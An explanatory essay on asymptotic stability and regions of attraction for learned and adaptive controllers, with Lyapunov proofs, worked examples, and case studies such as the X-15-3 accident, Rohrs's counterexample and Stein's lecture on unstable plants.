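# Asymptotic stability as a safety requirement for learned controllers

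## What it means for a learned controller to be asymptotically stable

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. It is asymptotically stable if the system, when it starts close enough to the equilibrium, stays close and eventually returns to it. For example, a pendulum hanging at rest swings a little after a light push and then settles. To make the same pendulum asymptotically stable when balanced upside down, we need a controller, which is a rule that picks a motor torque from the current angle and speed. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the theory of stability in his 1892 thesis, and engineers adopted it widely during the Cold War for aerospace guidance.

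Engineers traditionally derived such controllers from equations. A learned controller, often a neural network, comes from data or from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more of a numerical reward, the controller is usually called a policy. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, motivate the safety requirement with a self-driving car that improves as it drives. Whatever the learning algorithm tries, the car should be able to get back to a safe state, such as a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. Control theorists call this ability to recover asymptotic stability.

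### The closed loop and its equilibrium

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment; for a pendulum, its angle and angular speed. The dynamics f determine how the state changes under a control action u. In discrete time the system moves in steps, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and in continuous time it has a rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u). A policy π chooses the action from the state, u = π(x). Once the policy is in place no free choice remains, and the closed loop

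x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

runs on its own from any starting state. Stability belongs to this closed loop and never to the policy alone. A network that balances one pendulum may drop a heavier one.

An equilibrium is, in discrete time, a state that the closed loop maps to itself and, in continuous time, a state where the rate of change is zero. By convention, the desired equilibrium is at x = 0. This loses no generality, because x can always be defined as the deviation from the target.

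### Staying near and coming back

The standard definitions have the same shape in both kinds of time. Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, state them for continuous time, and Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, for discrete time. With ‖x‖ for the distance of the state from zero, the equilibrium is

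- *stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε at all later times;
- *attractive* if there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies that x(t) tends to 0;
- *asymptotically stable* if it is both stable and attractive;
- *exponentially stable* if there are positive constants k and λ such that ‖x(t)‖ ≤ k‖x(0)‖e^(−λt) for all starts close enough to 0.

One can read ε as a tolerance that the user sets and δ as the starting error that the designer may then permit. However small the tolerance, some δ must exist. Exponential stability also provides a useful guarantee on the speed of convergence, which asymptotic stability alone does not. The system dx/dt = −x is exponentially stable and goes from 1 to 0.01 in about 4.6 time units, while dx/dt = −x³ is only asymptotically stable and takes about 5,000.

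Stability and attraction do not imply each other, as Tan and Platzer note. A pendulum without friction is stable but never settles. The opposite case is harder to picture and matters more for safety, because a designer who has watched every trial end at the goal may think the job finished. Take a point moving in the plane, with distance r from the centre and angle θ, under

dr/dt = r(1 − r), dθ/dt = r(1 − cos θ).

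Every starting point except the exact centre converges to the goal at r = 1, θ = 0. But a point that starts on the circle r = 1 at a small positive angle first moves away from the goal, because its angle can only grow. It travels all the way round and approaches the goal from the other side. Halfway round, it is at distance 2 from the goal, however close it started. From 0.01 radians, reaching the halfway point takes about 200 time units. After the first 100, the point has moved only to about 0.02 radians, so a simulation that stopped then would make the system appear to be at rest.

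Koshiba (1967), in *An Example of Differential Equation such that Every Solution is Asymptotically Vanishing*, gives an equation whose solutions all tend to zero although its equilibrium is unstable, and credits earlier examples to Cesari and Vinograd. Koshiba recalls that bounded solutions imply stability in linear systems, so this cannot happen there. It can happen in nonlinear closed loops, which neural-network policies generally produce. Convergence alone does not limit how far the state strays along the way, so an aircraft whose controller guarantees only convergence could hit the ground before reaching equilibrium.

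### The region of attraction

Even the full definition is local. It requires a δ but sets no minimum size for it, so a controller can satisfy the definition even if it recovers only from errors of a micrometre or less. For safety, we want to know the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium.

A set is forward invariant if the closed-loop system never leaves it once inside. The region of attraction is always forward invariant, because the system also converges from every state along a converging trajectory. Berkenkamp and colleagues use "region of attraction" a little more loosely than textbooks do, applying it to any forward invariant set from which all trajectories converge rather than only the largest such set. In their framework, a safety failure is the divergence that follows when the state leaves the region,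 so the policy determines which states are safe.

### Lyapunov's one-step test

Convergence means that for every distance ε > 0, there is a time after which the state always stays within ε of the equilibrium. A finite simulation can't confirm this by itself, because the condition covers all later times. Lyapunov's method doesn't require following trajectories. It uses a function V of the state that, like an energy, is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The states with V(x) ≤ c form a sublevel set.

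In the discrete-time form that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the theorem assumes that the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. Take a bounded sublevel set. If

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every nonzero x in the set,

then every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the equilibrium. The set therefore lies inside the region of attraction.

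Bof and colleagues write out a version of this short proof. Since V falls at every step, it cannot rise above c, so the state never leaves the set. V keeps decreasing but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the whole trajectory would lie among states with L ≤ V(x) ≤ c, a closed and bounded set that excludes the equilibrium. The one-step drop in V is continuous and positive there, so it has a smallest value γ > 0, and after more than (c − L)/γ steps V would be below L, which is a contradiction. So L = 0, and in a bounded set V can approach zero only if the state approaches the equilibrium. Stability also follows, because a trajectory that starts in any smaller sublevel set stays there. The proof needs the set to be bounded because otherwise V might keep falling while the state went to infinity.

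The Lyapunov condition can be tested at one state by evaluating the policy and the dynamics once and comparing two values of V, without following the trajectory over infinite time. But the condition must hold at every state in the set. The set contains infinitely many states, and checking a sample of them proves nothing about the rest, which is why a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires the condition to hold over whole regions where V lies between two values.

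In continuous time the condition becomes dV/dt < 0 along the motion. If a candidate V fails this test, the equilibrium may still be asymptotically stable, since another V might pass. For example, the energy of a hanging pendulum with friction fails the test because it decreases while the pendulum moves but momentarily stops decreasing at the turning point of each swing, where the speed is zero. LaSalle's theorem, which Bof and colleagues state for discrete time, covers such cases. It allows V to stop decreasing at some states, provided that no trajectory can remain among them except the equilibrium itself.

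Bof and colleagues show that an exponentially stable equilibrium with smooth dynamics always has a Lyapunov function V near it. They construct V by adding up the squared distances ‖x(0)‖² + … + ‖x(N−1)‖² over N states of the trajectory, starting with the current one. One step later, the sum loses ‖x(0)‖² and gains ‖x(N)‖², which by the exponential bound is at most k²e^(−2λN)‖x(0)‖². For large enough N, the loss exceeds the gain, so V decreases. Writing V down this way requires knowing the trajectories, though, so the result is more useful for establishing that V exists than for finding it.

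### A worked example: an unstable system with a limited actuator

Consider a system with a single number as its state,

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

With u = 0, the state grows exponentially away from zero. The controller is u = −2x, clipped to the actuator's limits of −1 and 1.

For |x| ≤ 1/2 the clipping has no effect, so the closed loop is dx/dt = −x and the state decays as x(0)e^(−t). For x between 1/2 and 1 the action stays at −1 and dx/dt = x − 1, which is negative, so the state still moves toward 0, though slowly near x = 1. It follows x(t) = 1 − (1 − x(0))e^t until it reaches 1/2, which takes about 1.6 time units from 0.9 and about 6.2 from 0.999. At x = 1 the action exactly cancels the drift, so 1 is a second, unstable equilibrium. Beyond 1 the state grows without limit. The behavior for negative x is symmetric.

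The region of attraction is therefore the open interval (−1, 1). We can use V = x² to show that every state in this interval converges to 0 without solving the differential equation. The rate of change of V is dV/dt = 2x(x + u), which equals −2x² for 0 < |x| ≤ 1/2 and −2|x|(1 − |x|) for 1/2 < |x| < 1. Both are negative, so for every c below 1 the set x² ≤ c lies in the region of attraction, and together these sets fill (−1, 1). If the system starts at ±1 it stays there, and if it starts further out it diverges.

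A discrete-time version makes the one-step test visible. With steps of length 0.1 the system becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(x(t) + u(t)):

| State x | Action u | Next state | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.27 | 0.0900 | 0.0729 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.89 | 0.8100 | 0.7921 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 0.989 | 0.9801 | 0.9781 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | −1 | 1.011 | 1.0201 | 1.0221 |

No controller can bring the state back from beyond the edge of the interval. If x > 1, then dx/dt = x + u is at least x − 1, which is positive for every admissible u, so x keeps growing. This assumes an exact model and no disturbance; a steady outward push would narrow the interval.

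Stein (2003), in an article based on a 1989 lecture, says every control engineer should know that no controller with bounded authority can stabilise an unstable system from every starting state. Drift along the unstable direction grows with the state while the control stays bounded, so far enough out the control cannot overcome the drift. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have the same effect. Stein connects this with the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype, a fighter unstable by design, on landing in February 1989. Official conclusions were still pending when he gave the lecture, but press reports suggested that the control hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their speed limits.

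In the one-dimensional example, the controller recovers every state that any controller could, but this is not true in general. In *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues study a system that contains the same equation, dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, and a second state x₂ that decays by itself but responds to the same input. They distinguish the null controllable region, from which some input can steer the system to zero, from the region of attraction, from which a particular controller does so. Here the null controllable region is again |x₁| < 1. They start four controllers from x₁ = −0.8, x₂ = 2.8, and three converge. The fourth, u = −6x₁ − 3x₂ clipped to [−1, 1], works near zero but diverges from this start. The large x₂ makes the clipped action −1, which pushes x₁ away from zero and past −1 in about a tenth of a time unit.

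### When the policy is a neural network

The equilibrium of a linear closed loop x(t+1) = Ax(t) is asymptotically stable from every starting state exactly when all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value. There is no such formula for a neural network. Berkenkamp and colleagues train a small policy, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to balance a simulated pendulum. Even this policy has more than a thousand weights, and none of them alone shows whether the system is stable. The pendulum's motor is too weak to hold it beyond a certain angle, so this system too has states from which no policy can recover.

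If the closed loop is smooth at the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of its linear approximation there still usually determine whether the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. But they do not give the size of the region of attraction, as the diverging controller of Favez and colleagues illustrates. The desired state may also not be an equilibrium. If training leaves a small offset in the example above, so that u = −2x + 0.01 near zero, the system settles at 0.01 rather than zero. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) make the general point in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that safety-critical uses require guarantees on the closed loop that learned policies do not inherently provide.

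Researchers usually judge a learned policy by its average reward or success rate over trials. Suppose a network has learned the clipped controller perfectly for |x| ≤ 0.9 and outputs roughly zero further out, where it had no training data. Every trial that starts within 0.9 succeeds. If a trial starts at 0.92, where the clipped controller would have recovered, the state drifts past 1 in less than a tenth of a time unit, and after that no action can bring it back.

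Real policies also fail unevenly. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong et al., 2026) describes a robot manipulation policy that succeeds in 86% of trials, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the initial states. If trials are spread evenly across the initial states, the policy fails more than half the time in that quarter and about once in a hundred trials elsewhere. Success there means completing a task rather than converging to an equilibrium, but in either case an average success rate doesn't show where the failures are.

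A learned controller's success rate can fall when conditions change. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. Its reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from one initial condition. They then ran 1,152 simulated trials that varied the weather and how settled the car was at the start, among other things, and accepted 16.9% of them. The trials also varied two of the controller's switching thresholds, so the drop overstates the effect of new conditions alone. The controller also plays back a fixed schedule of commands and does not steer toward an equilibrium, so the result is evidence about how reliable trial averages are, not directly about stability.

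Sampling starting states much more densely helps, but it still leaves gaps. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates regions of attraction for learned controllers of a pendulum on a cart, a system with four state variables, from 80,979 sampled starts. The sampling concentrated on the outer boundary and left a hole near the origin, which the analysis treats as stable because stable samples surround it. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but trajectories that pass through the hole on their way to the origin need not visit every state in it, and the definition of stability concerns the states near the origin. A Lyapunov function that provably decreases throughout a sublevel set covering the hole would prove stability, whereas more samples would only make the gaps smaller.

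## Adaptive controllers that lost stability, 1967 to 1989

Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves in operation, are decades older than neural-network policies. The early ones learned very little, often just one number per control axis, the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Even this limited learning made some of them unstable.

### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound and to altitudes above 350,000 feet. At the top of a flight, the control surfaces had almost no air to push against, while lower down the same deflection turned the aircraft sharply. No single gain suited the whole flight, so one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that set its own gain.

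NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the method. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate given by a simple model of the desired response, and multiplied the difference by the gain. It raised the gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then held the oscillation below a preset size. Control engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. The MH-96 deliberately operated at the gain where the state stops converging, so it did not aim for asymptotic stability, and it depended on detecting changes in that gain in time.

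This worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA found that the aircraft responded almost identically across flight conditions, although the designers had started without accurate aerodynamic data. But NASA also found that the gain sometimes rose past the critical value in flight, and that mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation then made the aircraft's motion diverge.

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams piloted the X-15-3 on its last flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the timeline. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. NASA later explained that the motor, a commercial one, had flown without trouble at lower altitudes. The aircraft drifted in yaw, and three minutes after the arcing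 began Adams reported a spin. He came out of it after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the structural loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They attribute the accident to several factors besides the controller. The arcing started the sequence, management had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground control kept assuring Adams that he looked good when it had clear signs of malfunction. Adams also left the MH-96 engaged after switching to manual control; had he disengaged it, the oscillation would probably not have occurred. They list the controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, which was already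 known, as a contributing factor. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, so it provides little evidence of how often such controllers fail.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used simulation to test whether a controller with a stability proof would have saved the aircraft. They combined a nonlinear model of the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and spun into a dive while the gain cycled, much as in 1967. Unlike Adams's aircraft, it did not recover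 from the spin.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combines fixed gains, computed at ten points along the planned trajectory, with adaptive terms adjusted by a rule that has a stability proof. The rule ignores the part of the error caused by an actuator reaching its limit, and it keeps the adaptive terms bounded. With the same fault, the new controller completed the flight almost as well as it did without the fault, although the actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

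The simulation does not support Dydek and colleagues' further claim that all the X-15's flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulated fault was a loss of actuator effectiveness, which is exactly the uncertainty their design provides for, whereas the real fault was an intermittent electrical disturbance that also corrupted instruments. The new controller also measures more of the aircraft's state than the MH-96 did, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the proof.

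### What the proofs of 1980 required

By about 1980 several groups had proved global asymptotic stability for adaptive controllers, meaning convergence from every starting state. Most of these controllers follow a reference model, a small simulated system that responds to commands as the designer would like the real one to. A first-order example shows how the proofs work. Let the plant, which is the engineers' word for the system under control, and the reference model be

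dy/dt = −y + 2u, dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r,

where r is the command. The controller is u = k_y·y + k_r·r. With k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 the plant would match the model exactly, but the designer does not know the plant's coefficients and so cannot compute these gains. Instead the controller adjusts them from the error e = y − y_m:

dk_y/dt = −e·y, dk_r/dt = −e·r.

The stability proof uses a Lyapunov-like function of the error and the gains, V = e²/2 + (k_y + 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)². When V is differentiated and the equations above are substituted, every term containing an unknown cancels, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never rises, so the error and the gains stay bounded. If the command is also bounded, a short further argument shows that e tends to zero. The gains need not reach their ideal values, because V stops falling when the error is zero. They are guaranteed to reach them only if the command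 varies enough to determine those values.

The cancellation works because the plant really is first-order. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, explain that the general proofs require the designer to know an upper bound on the number of the plant's poles, which are the natural rates at which its motions grow or decay. The designer must also know the relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros (frequencies, possibly complex, that the plant blocks). The relative degree determines how far the output lags behind the input at high frequencies. A designer who knows it can keep the error from ever lagging by more than 90 degrees, so the adaptation cannot destabilise the loop however strongly it acts. The proofs also do not account for disturbances.

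### Rohrs's counterexample

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, then all at MIT, objected that no physical system satisfies these conditions. Every real plant has fast dynamics that the model omits, and every sensor picks up some disturbance, if only mains hum. Their 1982 conference paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, presented a counterexample, and the 1983 report corrected errors in its simulations.

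The counterexample uses the plant and reference model above, but the true plant has two additional poles at −15 ± 2i, which multiply its transfer function by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). Motions associated with these poles die out about 15 times as fast as the plant's own, and a constant input passes through them unchanged, so a designer would have good reason to leave them out. They would hardly matter to a fixed controller. The simulations start from k_y = −0.65, and a standard stability test shows that the loop with a constant gain remains stable until k_y reaches about −17, roughly 26 times the starting value.

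Rohrs and colleagues then let the controller adapt:

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then instability |
| 0 | constant 3 | output settles for a long time, then instability |

The last case can be worked out by hand. The command is zero, so the controller is meant to bring the measured output z = y + d to zero, where d is the constant disturbance. The adjustment rule becomes dk_y/dt = −z², so the gain k_y can never increase. With K = −k_y, the output settles to z = d/(1 + 2K) once the fast motions have died away, which is small when K is large but never zero. K therefore grows without limit, at the rate d²/(1 + 2K)².

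This growth in K would be harmless in the first-order model, which is stable for every positive K, but the real loop becomes unstable at K = 17. By the formula, this happens about 800 seconds after the start with d = 3, and about 22 hours after the start, a hundred times as long, with d = 0.3. This agrees with the finding of Rohrs and colleagues that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. Meanwhile, the measured error shrinks, from about 1.3 to less than 0.1 for d = 3, so an engineer watching only the output would think the controller was improving until shortly before it failed.

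Oscillating signals cause the same drift. Suppose the error contains a·sin(ωt + φ) and the measured output contains c·sin ωt. The controller multiplies the two and integrates the product. Their product averages ½ac·cos φ, which is generally not zero, so the gain acquires a term (½ac·cos φ)t that grows in proportion to time.

A faster failure occurs at 16.1 radians per second, where the plant with its extra poles delays a sinusoid by 180 degrees, so feedback that should oppose the error reinforces it. The controller's output contains an oscillation of size ½ac²t·cos φ, which grows until the loop amplifies its own signal on every pass. In the simulation with the oscillating command, this happened while the gains were still well inside the range that was stable according to a linearised analysis. The second command in the table did no harm because the delay at 8 radians per second is only 133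 degrees.

Rohrs and colleagues prove that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, meaning that no fixed number bounds the ratio of its output to its input. The proof covers only the mechanism, and they admit that the argument from there to instability of the whole loop is partly heuristic. They rely on simulation to confirm the instability. They nevertheless conclude that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs.

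### Replies and repairs

The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), appeared with an editor's note that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years and a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) writes that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". Anderson accepts that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, since several methods had failed unexpectedly, but argues that each failure can be explained and remedied. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* presents a later algorithm that stabilises the counterexample's plant and follows the sinusoidal command asymptotically.

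Most repairs keep the old adjustment rule but limit how it changes the gains. A dead zone stops the adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. Leakage, which includes the σ-modification and the e-modification, adds a term that pulls the gains back towards a chosen value. Projection keeps the gains within a range fixed in advance. A limit of K ≤ 10, for example, would have stopped the slow drift well short of 17. Another approach adds a fixed path in parallel with the plant, so that the combined output again lags by no more than 90 degrees.

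Nguyen notes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that robust modifications like these give up asymptotic tracking, so the error stays bounded but may not go to zero. In one example with very fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds makes the unmodified controller unstable. With Nguyen's own modification, the loop tolerates a delay of 0.28 seconds, but its output settles at 1.5 instead of 1.

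The designer also has to know something about the dynamics the model omits. A limit of 10 is safe only if the loop becomes unstable somewhere above 10, and the first-order model cannot be used to find that point. Nguyen finds that the σ- and e-modifications can stabilise Rohrs's plant, but only with settings chosen ad hoc. Even when the loop remains stable despite the fast dynamics, it may be stable only near the equilibrium. Rohrs and colleagues report that Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic obtained a local result of this kind in 1982, in which the region of stability depends on how much faster the omitted dynamics are than the modelled ones.

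### Stein's three facts about unstable plants

Stein, who had co-written the counterexample, also designed flight controls at Honeywell. In his lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989), he complained that control theorists had come to value mathematical rigour over physical consequences just as society was trusting them with more dangerous machines. He asked them to remember that unstable plants are harder to control by a calculable amount, that their controllers must not fail, and that their closed loops are stable only locally.

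Stein illustrates the difficulty with the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its unstable pole was as large as 6 radians per second in some flight conditions, so a small pitch error doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick. The computers' sampling rate and the bending of the fuselage limited the controller to frequencies below about 40 radians per second.

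A theorem of Hendrik Bode shows what these two numbers cost. The sensitivity S(ω) is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, so feedback helps where S is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. For a plant with one real unstable pole p, every stabilising controller satisfies

∫ ln S(ω) dω = πp,

with the integral taken over all positive frequencies. For a stable plant and controller the right-hand side is zero. Any improvement at one frequency must therefore be paid for at another, and an unstable plant adds a fixed surcharge. Suppose that the X-29's designers want S to rise in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second and then to stay flat, at a value M, up to 40. The integral becomes 40 ln M − 3 = 6π, so M is about 1.7. No choice of controller can lower it under these constraints.

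Flight specifications state the requirement as stability margins. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and the gain margin is the factor by which its gain can change before the same happens. Standard military specifications required 45 degrees and 6 decibels, which is a factor of two. Asymptotic stability is a yes-or-no property, whereas a margin measures how much model error the loop can tolerate before losing it. Stein's best design for the X-29 reached a phase margin of 35 degrees. Several teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the specification. It then completed 374 flights without incident, though with less room for error than the specification required. As a rule of thumb, Stein recommends a usable bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole, and the X-29's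 ratio was less than seven.

Margins of this kind apply to a controller with fixed gains. Rohrs's controller started with a gain margin of 26, far more than the specification requires, but its gains changed as it adapted until no margin was left.

Stein says that the controller must not fail, and he means it literally, because the pilot ejects or dies if it does. Even very good electronics fail once every thousand to ten thousand hours, so designers install several copies and take a vote among their outputs. In an adaptive controller, each copy integrates slightly different sensor noise, so the learned parameters drift apart at random and eventually differ by more than any threshold the designer sets for disagreement. Ordinary controllers with free integrators have the same problem. Designers usually solve this by making all copies process identical data, but then a design error affects every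 copy at once. The X-29 therefore carried three analog backups with simpler control laws.

Actuator limits make stability local. A control surface limited to 26 degrees per second, as on the X-15, can follow a swing of about 8 degrees either way at half a cycle per second but only 4 degrees at one cycle per second. Large commands therefore reduce the controller's bandwidth when it needs it most. When Stein simulated the X-29 design with rate limits, small commands produced normal responses. Larger ones drove the actuators to their maximum rate, and a very slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

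The crashed Gripen prototype was only about half as unstable as the X-29. In notes added in 2003, Stein reports that investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations involving actuator saturation. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but the aircraft crashed again in August 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded. Assuming a lower bandwidth when designing the control laws can help with rate limits, but by Bode's theorem it also worsens the sensitivity.

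Another of Stein's examples is the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986. At low power, more steam in the core strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The operators had withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30. When steam began to build up, the automatic controller inserted the rods available to it at full speed, which was too slow. Stein estimates the unstable pole at between 1.5 and 2 radians per second, much slower than the X-29's. The control system, in which Stein includes the operators and their rules, had brought the reactor to a state from which it could not safely recover, although no hardware had failed.

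Stein therefore asks engineers to limit the commands an operator can give. They must also verify that the worst disturbances the system will meet cannot push it out of its region of attraction.

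## What a stability proof is worth when the model is wrong

Stein's last requirement was that the worst disturbances not push a system out of its region of attraction. Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to check this, although Lyapunov's theorem assumes an exact model and no disturbances. Mainly between 1978 and 2004, control theorists worked out how much of the theorem's conclusion still holds without those assumptions.

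### The Lyapunov condition with an error term

Let F(x) = f(x, π(x)) be the next state according to the model. The true next state is F(x) + d, where d combines modelling error and disturbance and its size ‖d‖ is at most w. Suppose that under the model V falls at each step by at least a(‖x‖), where a is continuous and positive away from zero. Suppose also that V has Lipschitz constant L, so that moving the state by w changes V by at most Lw. Then

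V(F(x) + d) ≤ V(F(x)) + Lw ≤ V(x) − a(‖x‖) + Lw.

So V still falls wherever a(‖x‖) is greater than Lw.

Close to the equilibrium, V is almost zero and cannot fall by much, so a(‖x‖) is smaller than Lw and V may rise, but by at most Lw in one step. Suppose a(‖x‖) exceeds Lw at every state with b < V(x) ≤ c. Then V falls at each of these states, and one step from a state with V ≤ b takes V to at most b + Lw. If b + Lw is less than c, every trajectory that starts in the sublevel set V ≤ c enters the smaller set V ≤ b + Lw after finitely many steps and never leaves it. Control theorists call such a set an ultimate bound. The state ends up near the equilibrium but need not reach it, and the set it may wander in grows with the model error. If b + Lw is greater than c, one step could carry the state out of the original set, and this V no longer guarantees any bound on the state.

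The error d can include sensor error and dynamics the model omits. If the policy acts on a measurement that is off by e, its action changes by at most the policy's Lipschitz constant times ‖e‖, and the next state changes in proportion. A policy that reacts sharply to the state therefore turns a small sensor error into a large w. Omitted fast dynamics, as in Rohrs's counterexample, are harder to cover. Their effect depends on past control actions as well as the current state, so w has to allow for how strong those actions were.

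### The clipped controller with a push or a weak actuator

The system dx/dt = x + u, with u = −2x clipped to [−1, 1], has the region of attraction (−1, 1) when the model is exact. A constant push of 0.3, such as a steady wind, changes it to

dx/dt = x + u + 0.3.

Near zero this is dx/dt = −x + 0.3, so the state settles at 0.3. At the upper end the actuator gives −1 and dx/dt = x − 0.7, which is positive above 0.7. At the lower end the disturbance pushes the state toward zero, so the edge moves out to −1.3. The region of attraction becomes (−1.3, 0.7), and starts between 0.7 and 1, which are safe in the model, diverge in the real system. From 0.8 the state passes 1 after about 1.1 time units.

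If the actuator delivers only 80% of the commanded action, the dynamics near zero become dx/dt = x − 1.6x = −0.6x, so the state still converges to zero, but more slowly. The region of attraction shrinks to (−0.8, 0.8) because the actuator can now pull with a force of at most 0.8.

| True system | Resting point | Region of attraction |
|---|---|---|
| as modelled | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| push of 0.1 | 0.1 | (−1.1, 0.9) |
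| push of 0.3 | 0.3 | (−1.3, 0.7) |
| push above 0.5 | none that attracts | none |
| actuator at 80% | 0 | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| actuator at 60% | 0 | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| actuator below 50% | 0, but unstable | none |

The loss is gradual at first, but when strength drops below half, the controller abruptly goes from recovering from errors of 0.5 to recovering from none. An engineer who measured only how the region of attraction shrinks between 100% and 60% strength would not predict this.

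A real wind fluctuates, so suppose the push varies arbitrarily between −0.3 and 0.3. With steps of length 0.1, it moves the state by at most w = 0.03 per step. V = |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, so the push raises V by at most 0.03 per step. Under the model, V falls by 0.1|x| per step when |x| ≤ 1/2 and by 0.1(1 − |x|) when 1/2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. This decrease exceeds 0.03 exactly when 0.3 < |x| < 0.7. Every start within 0.7 of zero therefore approaches the interval [−0.3, 0.3], which is the ultimate bound because a state inside it cannot leave. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant push of 0.3 attains this one.

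With V = x², the same inequality cannot guarantee that V decreases. The Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] is 2, so Lw is 0.06, while V never falls by more than about 0.048 in a step. The bound is looser even though the closed loop and the wind are unchanged. A small tolerance calculated from one Lyapunov function is therefore only a lower bound on the true tolerance.

Better control can remove some of the damage. If the designer knows about the push of 0.3, the controller can subtract it, and the state settles at zero again. But the actuator is still too weak to bring the state back if it starts above 0.7. A higher gain also helps. With u = −10x, clipped as before, the push moves the resting point only to 0.033, and the loop tolerates any constant push below 0.9 instead of 0.5. Fast dynamics missing from the model still limit how high the gain can go.

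### When the state still converges

The push moved the resting point because it adds 0.3 everywhere, including at the equilibrium. The weak actuator did not move it because its error is 0.2|u|, which is 0.4|x| near zero and disappears at the equilibrium.

Suppose in general that the error is at most ε‖x‖. Suppose also that V behaves like a squared distance, so that under the model it falls by at least k‖x‖² and an error changes it by at most K‖x‖ per unit. Then

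V(true next state) ≤ V(x) − k‖x‖² + Kε‖x‖².

If ε is less than k/K, V falls at every state except zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium even though the model is wrong.

Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, apply this reasoning to model predictive control. A model predictive controller uses the model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed number of steps. It carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The lowest predicted cost usually serves as the Lyapunov function. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that, with a quadratic cost, smooth dynamics and the usual conditions on the end of the plan, the state still converges exponentially if the modelling error is small enough and does not move the equilibrium.

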